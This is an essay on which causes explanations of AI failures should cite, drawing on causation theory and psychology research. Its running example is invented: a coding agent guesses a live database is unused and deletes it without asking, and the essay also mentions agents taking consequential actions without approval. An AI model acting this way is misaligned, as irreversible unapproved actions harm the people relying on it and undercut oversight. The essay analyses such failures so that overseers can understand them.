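# What Explanations of AI Failures Should Report

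## The choice an explanation of a failure has to make

Explaining an AI failure means giving someone information about why a system did something it should not have done, or why it did not do its task. The research field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining failures and the outputs of AI systems in general. Nearly every failure depends on several conditions holding together, and an explanation usually names only some of them, so whoever writes the explanation, or designs the software that produces it, has to choose which ones to include.

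A system fails when it does something it should not, such as sending a private file to a stranger, or when it tries to do a task and does not succeed. A refusal is different because the system declines the request, rightly or wrongly, and the person who asked mostly wants to know what would change its answer.

An agent can also finish its task and still fail the person who set it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) to build a taxonomy of 23 ways an agent can depart from its user's expectations, such as taking consequential actions without approval. The taxonomy excludes pure capability limits, such as being unable to solve a coding problem. In a subsequent survey of 73 experienced users, the failures that people rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest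 to notice. The survey measured opinions about noticing, but an experiment with 36 people who oversaw agents points the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants ran tests and inspected outputs but still missed silent defects, because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably.

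Take an invented case. A company lets a coding agent tidy up its databases, and one night the agent deletes live data. Three conditions held that night:

- The agent had write access to the database (W), as it does in 95% of runs.
- The label that marks the database as live was missing (M), as it is in 2% of runs.
- The agent guessed that the database was unused instead of asking (G), as it does in 50% of runs.

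The agent deletes live data exactly when all three conditions hold. The conditions are independent, so the failure occurs in 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0095 of runs, or 0.95%. What should the company's engineers be told in the morning?

### Who is asking

An overseer is anyone who must judge, correct or answer for an AI system's behaviour, and what overseers want from an explanation depends in part on their job. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) argues that the field lacks agreement about the word "explainable" because several communities ask "Why?" of an AI system, and their concerns are compatible but not identical.

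*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who oversee AI systems by their goals. Developers want to debug and improve the system. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, use its outputs to make their own decisions. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, check it for fairness, robustness and compliance with rules. The paper also includes the subjects of decisions, such as patients and customers, who do not oversee the system but want to understand or contest what happened to them. One person can hold several of these roles, as when a developer audits a model.

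In the deletion case, the developer wants to know what to repair. The operator wants to know whether the agent will do this again and whether to trust it with another database. The auditor wants to know who should have kept the label in place and who gave the agent write access. A good answer to one of these questions may be nearly useless for another. If a different team is responsible for the labelling, learning that the label was missing helps the auditor decide which team to question next, but the developer may have nothing to repair except the agent's guessing.

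Some overseers also work on a different timescale. The transparency standard IEEE P7001, which *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises, has separate groups for accident investigators, safety certifiers, and lawyers and expert witnesses, alongside end users and the wider public. An investigator works backwards from one event, while a certifier has to judge future runs. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) similarly distinguishes developers, who may rely on debugging analyses early in a system's life, from operators or auditors, who may need evidence about the whole system over time.

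Some evidence suggests that current practice serves builders best. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people and found that 53% of AI builders thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of end-users. The question covered transparency in general, including disclosure labels and privacy policies, so the result is weak evidence about explanations of failures. The groups' needs may also be less divided than this suggests, since all three largely agreed that the main purposes of transparency are accuracy and privacy.

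### Why causation does not settle the matter

An obvious proposal is to report the cause. The trouble is that the best available theories of causation return more than one.

Those theories mostly use structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. Factors outside the model fix the values of some variables, which researchers call exogenous, and the equations then fix the rest, the endogenous ones. In the deletion case, outside circumstances settle whether W, M and G hold (1 if so, 0 if not), and a single equation settles whether the failure F occurs:

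F = W ∧ M ∧ G

The symbol ∧ means "and", so F is 1 only when all three conditions are 1. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we intervene on the model by replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value. We then leave the other equations alone and compute the result.

This makes the legal but-for test precise. A condition passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Setting W to 0 gives F = 0 ∧ 1 ∧ 1 = 0, so without write access there is no deletion. Setting either M or G to 0 has the same effect. All three conditions pass equally. Write access is present in 95% of runs and a missing label in 2%, but this doesn't affect the result because the test concerns one night, not how often each condition occurs.

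In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) discusses a forest fire of the same form, which needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. He counts both as causes.

The but-for test has a well-known gap. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw the bottle would have shattered anyway, from Billy's rock, so her throw fails the test. Nearly everyone still wants to call it the cause. The notion of an actual cause is meant to capture this. In Halpern's version, a fact (or several facts taken together) is an actual cause of an outcome under three requirements:

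1. The fact and the outcome both really occurred.
2. Changing the fact, while holding some set of other variables at the values they really had, would make the outcome disappear. The set may be empty.
3. No smaller part of the fact would do the same job.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not an actual cause. The same reasoning would apply if a clean-up script had been due to delete the company's database a minute after the agent did. The data would have been lost anyway, but the agent's deletion would still be the actual cause of the loss because the script would have found nothing left to delete.

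When no variables are held fixed, the second requirement is the but-for test, and Halpern proves that a but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition that he and Judea Pearl have developed. So W, M and G are all actual causes in the deletion case, and the refinement needed for Suzy and Billy doesn't narrow the choice among them.

The definition is disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. But much of the dispute is about awkward cases like the two throws, and the deletion is not one of them.

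The theory also does not determine how long the list of causes should be. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, stress that every causal claim is relative to a model, and that C may cause E in one model but not in a closely related one. Suppose the engineers leave W out of their model because every agent in the company has write access and nobody thinks of it as something that could vary. Then W cannot appear among the causes. If they add a variable for the confirmation prompt that nobody installed, the list grows to four. Whoever builds the model has therefore already narrowed down the possible causes before anyone runs the test.

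### Listing causes and explaining

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) did the most to bring this problem to the attention of AI researchers. It reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller separates causal attribution, which is working out the causes, from explanation, which also involves selecting some of them and communicating them to another person. Extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it is attribution. Miller argues that lay users in particular cannot be expected to turn such a chain into an explanation.

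According to the survey, explanations between people are contrastive, selected and social. They are contrastive because someone who asks why something happened usually means "why this rather than that?", even if they leave the second half unsaid. For example, "she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

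An explanation has to select from many causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted the causes in a story of a fatal car accident that was only a few paragraphs long, and found over 20 events and 30 causes. People explaining an event offer one or two causes. Miller reports that they tend to choose events that are unusual, recent or deliberate, and whatever separates the event being explained from its contrast case.

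Miller describes a candidate for a neutral measure that would select among causes. The measure, due to Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, scores a cause's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In the deletion case the outcome already depends on each condition, so N is 0 and W, M and G all score 1, which gives no basis for selecting one over the others.

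People fit explanations to what the listener already believes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) builds this into its formal definition of explanation, with an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Someone who asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer, and already knows that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, learns nothing from being told so. Similarly, an engineer who removed the database label herself already knows about M, so she needs to hear about the guess.

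Miller adds that statistics alone make poor explanations. A student who wants to know why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. Similarly, the fact that 0.95% of the agent's runs end this way does not explain why one did on the night in question.

The survey contains some evidence for saying less. In a study by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme, as if the hours now mattered less. In a further study, the effect disappeared once participants learned that the details had been selected at random, which suggests that people assume they are told things for a reason. An engineer who reads a list of thirty conditions may likewise assume that each one is there for a reason.

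But the survey also includes evidence in favor of complete explanations. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best understanding of the system, although they took more effort to use, and the researchers judged completeness more important than soundness. A dilution effect in predictions about a student does not show that an engineer looking for a fault is better off with a short list.

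Miller's survey shaped explainable AI partly because it criticized the field. Miller wrote that most researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps non-experts. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) applied this argument to the methods then in use. Most of these fit a simple model to a small region of a complex one, for instance by giving each input feature a single weight. The paper compares the result to Newtonian physics, which works well within its range but misleads anyone who does not know where the range ends. It asks the field to turn towards explanations that are contrastive, selective and interactive, so that people can question and contest a decision.

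The survey can carry only part of the weight that later work has placed on it. Its evidence is about everyday explanation, and a good deal of it concerns which explanations people offer, prefer or believe. An overseer may prefer an explanation that does not help to repair anything. Miller himself notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces could be better than the true one, which is a worrying property in an account of why a database disappeared. The findings make a strong case that people will select. Which selection serves an overseer is a separate question, and there are four main answers to it:

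- **The abnormal condition.** The explanation should name whatever was rare or broke a rule, which in the deletion case is most plausibly the missing label.
- **The difference from a contrast case.** The explanation should name what separates the failure from a chosen comparison, so that it cites the guess if the comparison is a run in which the agent asked about an equally unlabelled database, and the label if the comparison is a run in which only the label was different.
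- **The condition whose change would prevent or reproduce the failure.** The explanation should name a smallest change that would have stopped the deletion, for which any one of the three conditions will do, or a smallest set of conditions that brings it about again, for which it takes all three.
- **All contributing conditions.** The explanation should report W, M and G together and leave it to the overseer to decide which of them matters.

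## Citing what was abnormal

People usually say that a spark caused a fire and rarely mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. John Stuart Mill thought such selections capricious, but the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people follow a rule, which is to name the condition that was abnormal. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) quotes Hart and Honoré's definition of a cause as "a difference from the normal course which accounts for the difference in the outcome".

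What counts as normal depends on the setting. If a laboratory keeps oxygen out of part of an experiment and a fire breaks out there, Hart and Honoré say it would not be absurd to call the oxygen the cause. They also deny that our choice of cause reflects only what the listener doesn't yet know. Someone who learns from science that fires need oxygen will still say that a dropped cigarette caused the fire.

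In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this into a model of everyday explanation, the abnormal conditions focus model. A person first uses the but-for test to find the conditions without which the event would not have happened, then picks the abnormal one, meaning the one that separates the event from a comparison case. The first step excludes facts that are rare but irrelevant. If the coding agent deleted the company's live data on 29 February, the date was unusual, but the agent would have deleted the data on any other date too.

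In the deletion case, write access (W), the missing label (M) and the agent's guess (G) all pass the first step. The label is missing in only 2% of runs, so the model picks M.

### Three kinds of norm

A condition can be abnormal in three ways. It can depart from a statistical norm, which means it is rare. It can break a prescriptive norm, such as a law, a moral rule or an office policy. Or it can depart from a norm of proper functioning, when part of a machine or an organism isn't doing what it should.

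The missing label may be abnormal in all of these ways. Guessing is not rare, since the agent does it in half of its runs, but it would break a prescriptive norm if the company required its agents to ask before deleting anything.

Breaking a rule can affect whom people see as the cause of a problem, even when many people break that rule. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment that Knobe ran with a colleague. Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, though in practice both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later that day the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with a single statement that either the professor or the assistant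 had caused the problem, so no one had to choose between the two. Average agreement was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

Perhaps the participants were simply blaming the professor. That would make the pattern less useful for explaining failures, since finding someone to blame is different from finding something to repair. To check, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, two stories with nobody to blame. In one story, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 out of 7 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other story, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery together, though only the black one should be there. Participants rated the red wire's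 contact 4.9 as a cause and the black wire's 2.7. The philosophers showed the same pattern in both stories. The doctor's 3.9 is slightly below the midpoint of the scale, so participants saw the rule-breaking decision as more of a cause than the pharmacist's without quite agreeing that it caused the recovery.

Videos of moving objects give a similar result. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, showed 275 people clips in which two balls collide near a paddle, stopping each one before a ball reached the goal. Before each clip, they told participants either that the balls should not collide or that the paddle was doing the wrong thing. When asked what would cause the ball to reach the goal, participants chose an event more often if it broke the rule, even though the footage was the same under both rules. No outcome had happened yet, so there was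 nothing to blame anyone for. A further experiment varied how much the objects seemed like agents, and the effect did not change.

However, the size of the effect varied. In the first experiment, the odds of choosing an event rose about fourteenfold in one clip when it broke the rule, but less than threefold in another. Henne and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to recency, people's preference for whatever happened last. An engineer reading a log from top to bottom could plausibly have the same bias, and citing what was abnormal would not correct it.

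### Why the abnormal condition is worth changing

None of this shows that people are right to select causes as they do. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that they are, and their argument remains the best case for this kind of explanation. They start by asking what the idea of "the cause" could add for someone who has a full causal model of an event and can already work out what would have happened under any change to it.

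They answer that the model contains everything a person could change to get a different outcome, while the causes people name tend to be the things they should change. A student who failed a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second fact is useful to her.

People follow the same pattern when they imagine what might have been. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr. Jones, who was on his way home from work when a truck driver killed him. In one version Jones had left work early, and in the other he had taken an unusual route. Participants completed the family's thought "if only...". They tended to undo whichever part of Jones's day was unusual, and seldom wished that he had done something unusual instead. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that causal judgments depend on these imagined alternatives.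 If people imagine a run in which the label was present and the data survived, they will call the missing label a cause, but they may never imagine the agent without its usual write access.

The reason to start with the abnormal condition depends on the kind of norm it violates. If the norm is statistical, the reason is that the repair will carry over to other cases. Suppose a journal's reviewer rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. Either sending the paper to a different reviewer or removing the word would have prevented the rejection. But an author who writes all her future papers without "and" has learned the wrong lesson, because she will hardly ever meet this reviewer again.

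Citing the rarest condition also identifies the fix that would change the fewest runs, as a rough calculation for the deletion case shows. The failure needs all three conditions, so permanently removing any one of them would prevent every such deletion. Making sure the label is always present would change 2% of runs, making the agent always ask would change 50%, and taking away its write access would change 95%.

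When moral norms are involved, a repair can either correct something bad or make something good worse. The department could keep its pens by stopping the professor from taking them, or by letting him continue and stopping the assistant, who has done nothing wrong.

Hitchcock and Knobe illustrate proper functioning with a factory in which Lauren should oil a machine and Jane should not. Lauren forgets, and the machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but then somebody would have had to cover Jane's work, and the two would have had to coordinate every day. Getting Lauren to do her job returns the factory to a state its designers had planned for. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated Lauren 3.34 and Jane 0.37 as the cause of the breakdown.

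The argument has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. They say that people who follow these criteria perfectly will still sometimes miss the best intervention, and that the criteria don't account for economic cost. If another company owns the database and won't label it, M is both the most abnormal condition and the hardest to change.

### When people name the normal condition

The preference for abnormal causes reverses in some situations. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard in which two balls roll towards a third, and each has to pass through a blocker first. Participants learned from ten clips that one blocker lets a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. In the last clip, both balls got through and the third ball went through a gate. Participants named the ball that had been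 unlikely to get through when it took both balls to move the third, and the likely one when either ball would have been enough.

So whether to cite what was abnormal depends on whether the failure needed all the conditions or only one of them.

A simple measure of causal strength gives both halves of the pattern. Score each condition 1 in the runs where it holds and 0 in the others, score the failure in the same way, and take the correlation between the two over all runs. For a condition C that the failure F cannot do without, this correlation works out as

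r = √[ P(F) × (1 − P(C)) / ( P(C) × (1 − P(F)) ) ]

In the deletion case, P(F) is 0.0095. For the missing label, r = √[0.0095 × 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.9905)], which is about 0.69. For the guess, r is 0.10, and for write access it is 0.02. Write access has almost no correlation with deletions because the agent nearly always has it and a deletion almost never follows.

Now leave write access aside and imagine a worse agent, which deletes live data if *either* the label is missing or it guesses. The failure then occurs in 1 − 0.98 × 0.50 = 51% of runs. The guess is present in 98% of those failures and the missing label in only 4%. The correlations change places:

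| Condition | Failure needs both | Failure needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label (2% of runs) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Guess (50% of runs) | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The measure simplifies one by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, which *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the full version, the runs people imagine are biased towards what actually happened, and a stability parameter *s* between 0 and 1 sets the strength of that bias. At *s* = 0, people imagine runs at their ordinary frequencies, and the full version reduces to the plain correlation above.

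Rehder and colleagues fitted the parameter to each person's answers and found a median of about 0.26. With that value, the scores in the deletion case become 0.73 for the label, 0.34 for the guess and 0.09 for write access. For the worse agent, in a run where both conditions held, they become 0.37 for the label and 0.79 for the guess. In both cases the scores for the label and the guess are closer together than before, but the conditions rank in the same order.

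Their experiment tested how well such measures predict people's judgments in a more realistic setting. They taught 47 students a system of four hormones in mice, in which hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C can produce D. The students then made judgments about five mice, including how far D was present because of A, B or C. The Quillien and Lucas measure uses an earlier model of how people imagine alternatives. The researchers compared that model with two new ones and with a baseline that ignores what happened in each mouse. The earlier model fitted about 40% of students best, and one of the new models did almost as well.

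The predictions closely matched average judgments about causes, with a correlation of about 0.95, but fit individual students much less well. Within individual students the correlation was 0.73, and the baseline best described about a fifth of them. The leading models also underrated the more distant hormone A when all four were present. The experiment did not vary how rare a cause was, so it supports the general approach but not the reversal in particular. The individual differences matter for overseers too, because an explanation that suits the average reader may not suit the person on call.

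### What listeners infer

If speakers select causes in a regular way, listeners can infer other facts about the situation from the cause a speaker names. Kirfel and colleagues illustrate this with a student who must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. Her friend knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but has forgotten which. The student tells the friend that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess from this that anatomy was her weak subject.

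Two experiments tested this kind of inference. In the first, participants knew how the causes combined, heard an explanation that named one of them, and inferred whether that cause was normal. In the second, participants knew whether the named cause was normal and inferred how the causes combined. Both results held whether "abnormal" meant rare or rule-breaking.

Explanations of AI failures probably also imply that the cause they cite was abnormal. Suppose the company's software always reports the last condition in the log, and so reports that the agent deleted the data because it guessed. This is true, since the guess was one of the causes. But an engineer who knows that the failure needed several conditions may conclude that this agent rarely guesses, when it guesses in half of its runs, and treat the guess as a one-off. An accurate explanation can therefore mislead through its choice of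 which cause to cite.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) goes further and derives the selection pattern from the aims of a helpful speaker. Its example is a thatched house that burns down in a drought, but the same reasoning applies to the missing label and the agent's guess. An engineer knows that the label was missing and that the agent guessed, but not how these facts are related to the deletion. She considers four possibilities equally likely: only the label matters, only the guess matters, the failure needs both, or either is enough.

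The speaker does not know how the engineer plans to use the answer, so he imagines her playing what Harding and colleagues call a manipulation game. She must choose one condition to change, and she wins a point for every possible run where the change would alter the outcome.

If he says "because the label was missing", she can rule out the possibility that only the guess matters. Over the three possibilities that remain, choosing the label wins her two-thirds of a point on average and choosing the guess wins one-third. So she will choose the label. If he names the guess, she will choose the guess by the same reasoning. The speaker, who knows how the system really works, should therefore name whichever condition would win her more points:

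- If the failure needs both conditions, changing the label alters the outcome in 50% of runs, because the guess is present in 50% of them. Changing the guess alters it in only 2%. He should name the label.
- If either condition is enough, changing the label alters the outcome in the 50% of runs where the agent doesn't guess. Changing the guess alters it in the 98% of runs where the label is present. He should name the guess.

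The reversal follows without a special rule about abnormality. A listener who understands the speaker's reasoning can also draw the inferences that Kirfel and colleagues observed.

The engineer in the game wins points for producing failures as well as for preventing them. When the failure needs both conditions, 49 of the label's 50 percentage points come from runs in which the agent guessed and the label was present, so removing the label would have caused a deletion. If only prevention counted, the label and the guess would tie, since fixing either would stop the same 1% of runs from ending in a deletion. The derivation therefore gives overseers more reason to know about the rare condition than to repair it, because it shows that the label is the only thing protecting the data in about half of all runs. The reason to repair the label first has to come from elsewhere, such as Hitchcock and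 Knobe's point about disturbing as little as possible.

The advantage of citing the abnormal condition also depends on the speaker not knowing the listener's plans. In another version of the fire, the listener has a thatched roof himself and is wondering whether to replace it. A helpful speaker who knows this will mention the thatch, even if thatched roofs are common. Likewise, a developer who can retrain the agent but cannot change the databases would benefit more from hearing about the guess. On this account, citing what was abnormal is a sensible default for explanation software, which often doesn't know the reader's plans, but less so for a colleague, who usually does.

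Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows exactly what happened and wants only to help. Their derivation also defines abnormality by frequency, so it does not explain why people cite the professor who took a pen.

### Objections

If a condition can be abnormal because it breaks a rule, the choice of which condition to cite will depend on whose rules count. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which pro-life and pro-choice participants made different causal judgments about acts intended to end the life of a fetus. People could also disagree, though less sharply, about what caused the data to be deleted. A security auditor may hold that no agent should ever have write access to a live database, which would make W the abnormal condition even though it holds in 95% of runs. The team that deployed the agent will probably cite the label, which is another team's responsibility.

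Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people merge frequency and rules into one sense of how normal something is. They don't say how much weight each should get, so their account cannot settle a dispute between the auditor and the team. Engineered systems often come with written policies and design documents, which partly solve this problem because readers can accept them as the standard for what counts as a malfunction without admiring whoever wrote them. When the documents conflict or don't cover a case, it would help to state the norm together with the condition, for example that the label was missing, which happens in 2% of runs and breaks the labelling policy. The auditor can then see which standard the explanation relies on and can reject it.

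A second problem is that faults can become normal. Suppose the company neglects its labels for years, until they are missing in 98% of runs. The agent then deletes live data in about 47% of runs. The correlation between a missing label and deletion falls from 0.69 to 0.13, while the correlation between the guess and deletion rises to 0.93. Anyone who selects causes by frequency will stop mentioning the labels when the company has the most reason to fix them.

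The usual reply is that the labels ought to be there, so their absence still breaks a rule. The pen experiment supports this by showing that a common violation can still stand out, since the professors in the story took pens habitually and participants still named Professor Smith. But the reply works only where somebody has made a rule. In the original deletion case, the guess is fairly common, and if no policy forbids it, it isn't abnormal in any sense. Yet it contributed to every deletion, and it is the only one of the three conditions that is part of the agent's own behaviour. New kinds of AI systems are likely to have many habits that nobody has thought to forbid yet. This seems to me the most serious weakness of selecting by abnormality.

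Cheng and Novick reject abnormality altogether. They point out that it cannot by itself separate conditions from irrelevant facts. A man may be wearing his wedding ring, as he always does, when his flat explodes. The ring and the oxygen are equally normal, but only the oxygen contributed to the explosion. Hilton and Slugoski's first step deals with this, but it adds a second mechanism. Common causes are a harder problem for the abnormality view. People readily say that gravity makes things fall, and a widespread virus is still the cause of the disease it produces. Sunlight may be a cause of skin cancer even though nearly everyone is exposed to it and few get the disease.

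Their alternative needs only covariation. Take the set of cases that the question is implicitly about, which they call the focal set. A factor is a cause if the effect is noticeably more frequent with it than without it in that set:

ΔP = P(effect when the factor is present) − P(effect when it is absent)

For a forest fire, the focal set is other days in the same forest. Lightning varies across those days and fires are more frequent when it strikes, so lightning is a cause. Oxygen is present every day, so the probability of fire without it cannot be calculated. It counts as an enabling condition because it makes a difference in other sets of cases. Unlike naming the oxygen, naming the lightning also helps people predict the next fire.

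In the original deletion case, ΔP is 0.475 for the missing label, 0.019 for the guess and 0.010 for write access, so it selects the same condition as abnormality does. ΔP also gives the reversal when either of two conditions is enough. If their frequencies are 2% and 50%, the rare one gets 0.50 and the common one 0.98. The manipulation game gives the same numbers, and Harding and colleagues note that their reward coincides with a causal version of ΔP when every variable has two values. For frequencies, then, covariation explains everything that abnormality was supposed to explain, and also the reversal, which a plain preference for the abnormal cannot explain.

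ΔP also works somewhat better than the correlation for chronic faults. When labels are missing in 98% of runs, the missing label's ΔP is still 0.475, because ΔP does not depend on how common missing labels are. The guess now ranks higher, at 0.93, but the missing label is still detectable, which it is not with the correlation. It becomes undetectable only if labels are missing in every run, and even then the engineers can recover it by widening the focal set to include databases elsewhere that do have labels.

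Covariation alone doesn't explain how rules affect causal judgments. In the experiment by Henne and colleagues, participants saw the same clip under two different rules, and their answers changed with the rule even though the balls and the paddle moved in the same way. A defender of covariation could reply that the rule changed the focal set, because someone who hears that the balls should not collide compares the clip with others in which they don't. That is plausible, but the explanation then still depends on norms, because they determine which cases belong in the comparison.

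Hilton himself later moved in this direction. In *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), he treats the explanation of an event as whatever distinguishes it from a particular case in which the event did not happen, and leaves what the two cases share in the background. A normal run is an obvious choice for the comparison case, but an engineer can choose others.

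## Citing what differs from a contrast case

Suppose an engineer, a developer and a security auditor all ask why an agent deleted some data, but each has a different contrast case in mind. The engineer compares the failed run with an earlier run in which the agent guessed just as rashly, but a label marked the database as live. The developer compares it with a case where another agent found an unlabelled database and asked about it. The auditor compares it with a read-only deployment, where the agent can look at databases but cannot change them.

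| Run | Write access | Label missing | Agent guessed | What sets the failure apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Yesterday's run | Yes | No | Yes | The missing label |
| An agent that asked first | Yes | Yes | No | The guess |
| A read-only deployment | No | Yes | Yes | The write access |

Each answer is true, but it helps only the person whose comparison it fits. Telling the auditor about the missing label would not help her, because the label was also missing in the read-only deployment.

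### Whether every "why" needs a "rather than"

Philosophers call the comparison in a why-question the foil. On the contrastive view, "why did it fail?" has no answer until someone specifies a foil. Hilton holds this view, and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) quotes his summary: "Every *why* question thus has an implicit *rather than* built into it."

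The best argument for this view comes from causes that rarely produce their effects. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Most of them never do, so if Smith has paresis, his syphilis is a poor explanation of why he got it. But it is a good explanation of why he got paresis when Jones, who never had syphilis, did not. It doesn't explain why Smith got paresis when Doe, who also had untreated syphilis, did not. Smith's medical history is the same in all three questions, so how well his syphilis answers them must depend on the foil.

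Similarly, fewer than half of the runs with a missing label end in deletion, but the missing label still explains why the agent deleted the data last night and not yesterday.

Tools that give each input feature a weight also need a contrast case, even though they seem to do without one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask what these tools measure a feature's contribution against. To measure how much a person's salary affected a loan decision, a tool has to compare it with some other salary, and the method doesn't determine which. The problem is worse with images, because a tool cannot remove a pixel, only change its value. If it compares the image with a plain grey one, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If it compares the image with a blurred copy, the system seems to ignore colour and rely only on fine texture.

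Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Like Hilton and Slugoski's first step, this condition excludes irrelevant facts such as the date. It also excludes the write access, which was a cause but was also present in yesterday's run, so only the missing label remains.

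Not everyone accepts that every question needs a foil. David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and he treats plain why-questions separately from contrastive ones. An accident investigator who wants to know everything that led to the deletion is asking a plain question, so all three conditions belong in the answer. David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and adds that older theories of explanation could account for them even if they were.

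These objections are fair, but most of the contrastive view still holds. The investigator's question can be answered without a contrast case, but the answer is a list of conditions. Someone who wants a single condition still has to say what the comparison is.

### Miller's two definitions

Lipton's condition leaves it unclear what counts as a counterpart. For example, if yesterday's agent and last night's agent got write access from different passwords, it is unclear whether one's access corresponds to the other's. Miller answers this with structural causal models, in which the counterpart of a fact is the same variable with a different value.

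His definitions cover counterfactual and bifactual questions. A counterfactual question compares what happened in a situation with something that did not, as in "why did the agent delete the data rather than ask?" A bifactual question compares two things that both happened, as in "why did it delete the data last night but leave them alone yesterday?"

Write S for the structural model, u for the outside circumstances, φ for the fact and ψ for the foil. X stands for one or more variables, with values x in the actual case and y in the contrast case. For a counterfactual question, the pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ when:

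1. X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in (S, u).
2. ψ is false in (S, u).
3. Some intervention on S gives a model S\* in which X = y is part of an actual cause of ψ in (S\*, u).
4. Every variable in X has different values in x and y.
5. No larger set of variables meets conditions 1 to 4.

In words, something about the situation helped produce the fact, and a different value of the same thing would have helped produce the foil. Condition 4 is Lipton's difference condition. Condition 5 stops the explainer from leaving out part of a difference.

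For a bifactual question, the foil has its own situation (S′, u′), so there is no need to imagine an intervention:

1. X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in (S, u).
2. X = y is part of an actual cause of ψ in (S′, u′).
3. Every variable in X has different values in x and y.
4. No larger set of variables meets conditions 1 to 3.

Here the pair describes a factor that helped produce each outcome and differed between the two cases. Comparing last night with yesterday gives only ⟨label missing, label present⟩. If yesterday's agent had also asked before acting, the guess would qualify too, so a comparison is more informative when the cases differ in fewer ways.

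Miller's account, like Halpern and Pass's, depends on what the listener knows. The pair counts as an explanation only for someone who accepts that φ happened and ψ did not, and who does not already know the information in it.

Under the counterfactual definition, some foils are too vague to help explain the deletion. If the engineers ask "why did the agent delete the data rather than not delete them?", all three conditions qualify, which is the same list the but-for test gave.

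A more specific foil fixes this. Suppose a run can end in four ways. If the agent does not guess, it asks. If it guesses but sees a label, it leaves the data alone. If it guesses, sees no label and lacks write access, the database blocks it. Otherwise it deletes the data. When it does delete the data, the guess explains why it did so rather than ask, the missing label explains why it did so rather than leave the data alone, and the write access explains why it did so rather than run into a block. Whoever requests the explanation therefore has to say which kind of success they had in mind, not just "rather than succeed".

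Merhout and Inclezan built a program that answers counterfactual questions about nurses' work schedules. The scheduling software follows written policies and incurs a penalty for each one it breaks, such as 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference or 7 points for putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three. When a user asks why the software made a certain choice, the program simulates a schedule without that choice and looks for new penalties. If the user asks why Zelda works days, the program can answer that any other shift would go against her stated preference. This is easier than explaining most AI failures because the software's reasons are written down as rules with set penalties.

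### The comparisons open to an overseer

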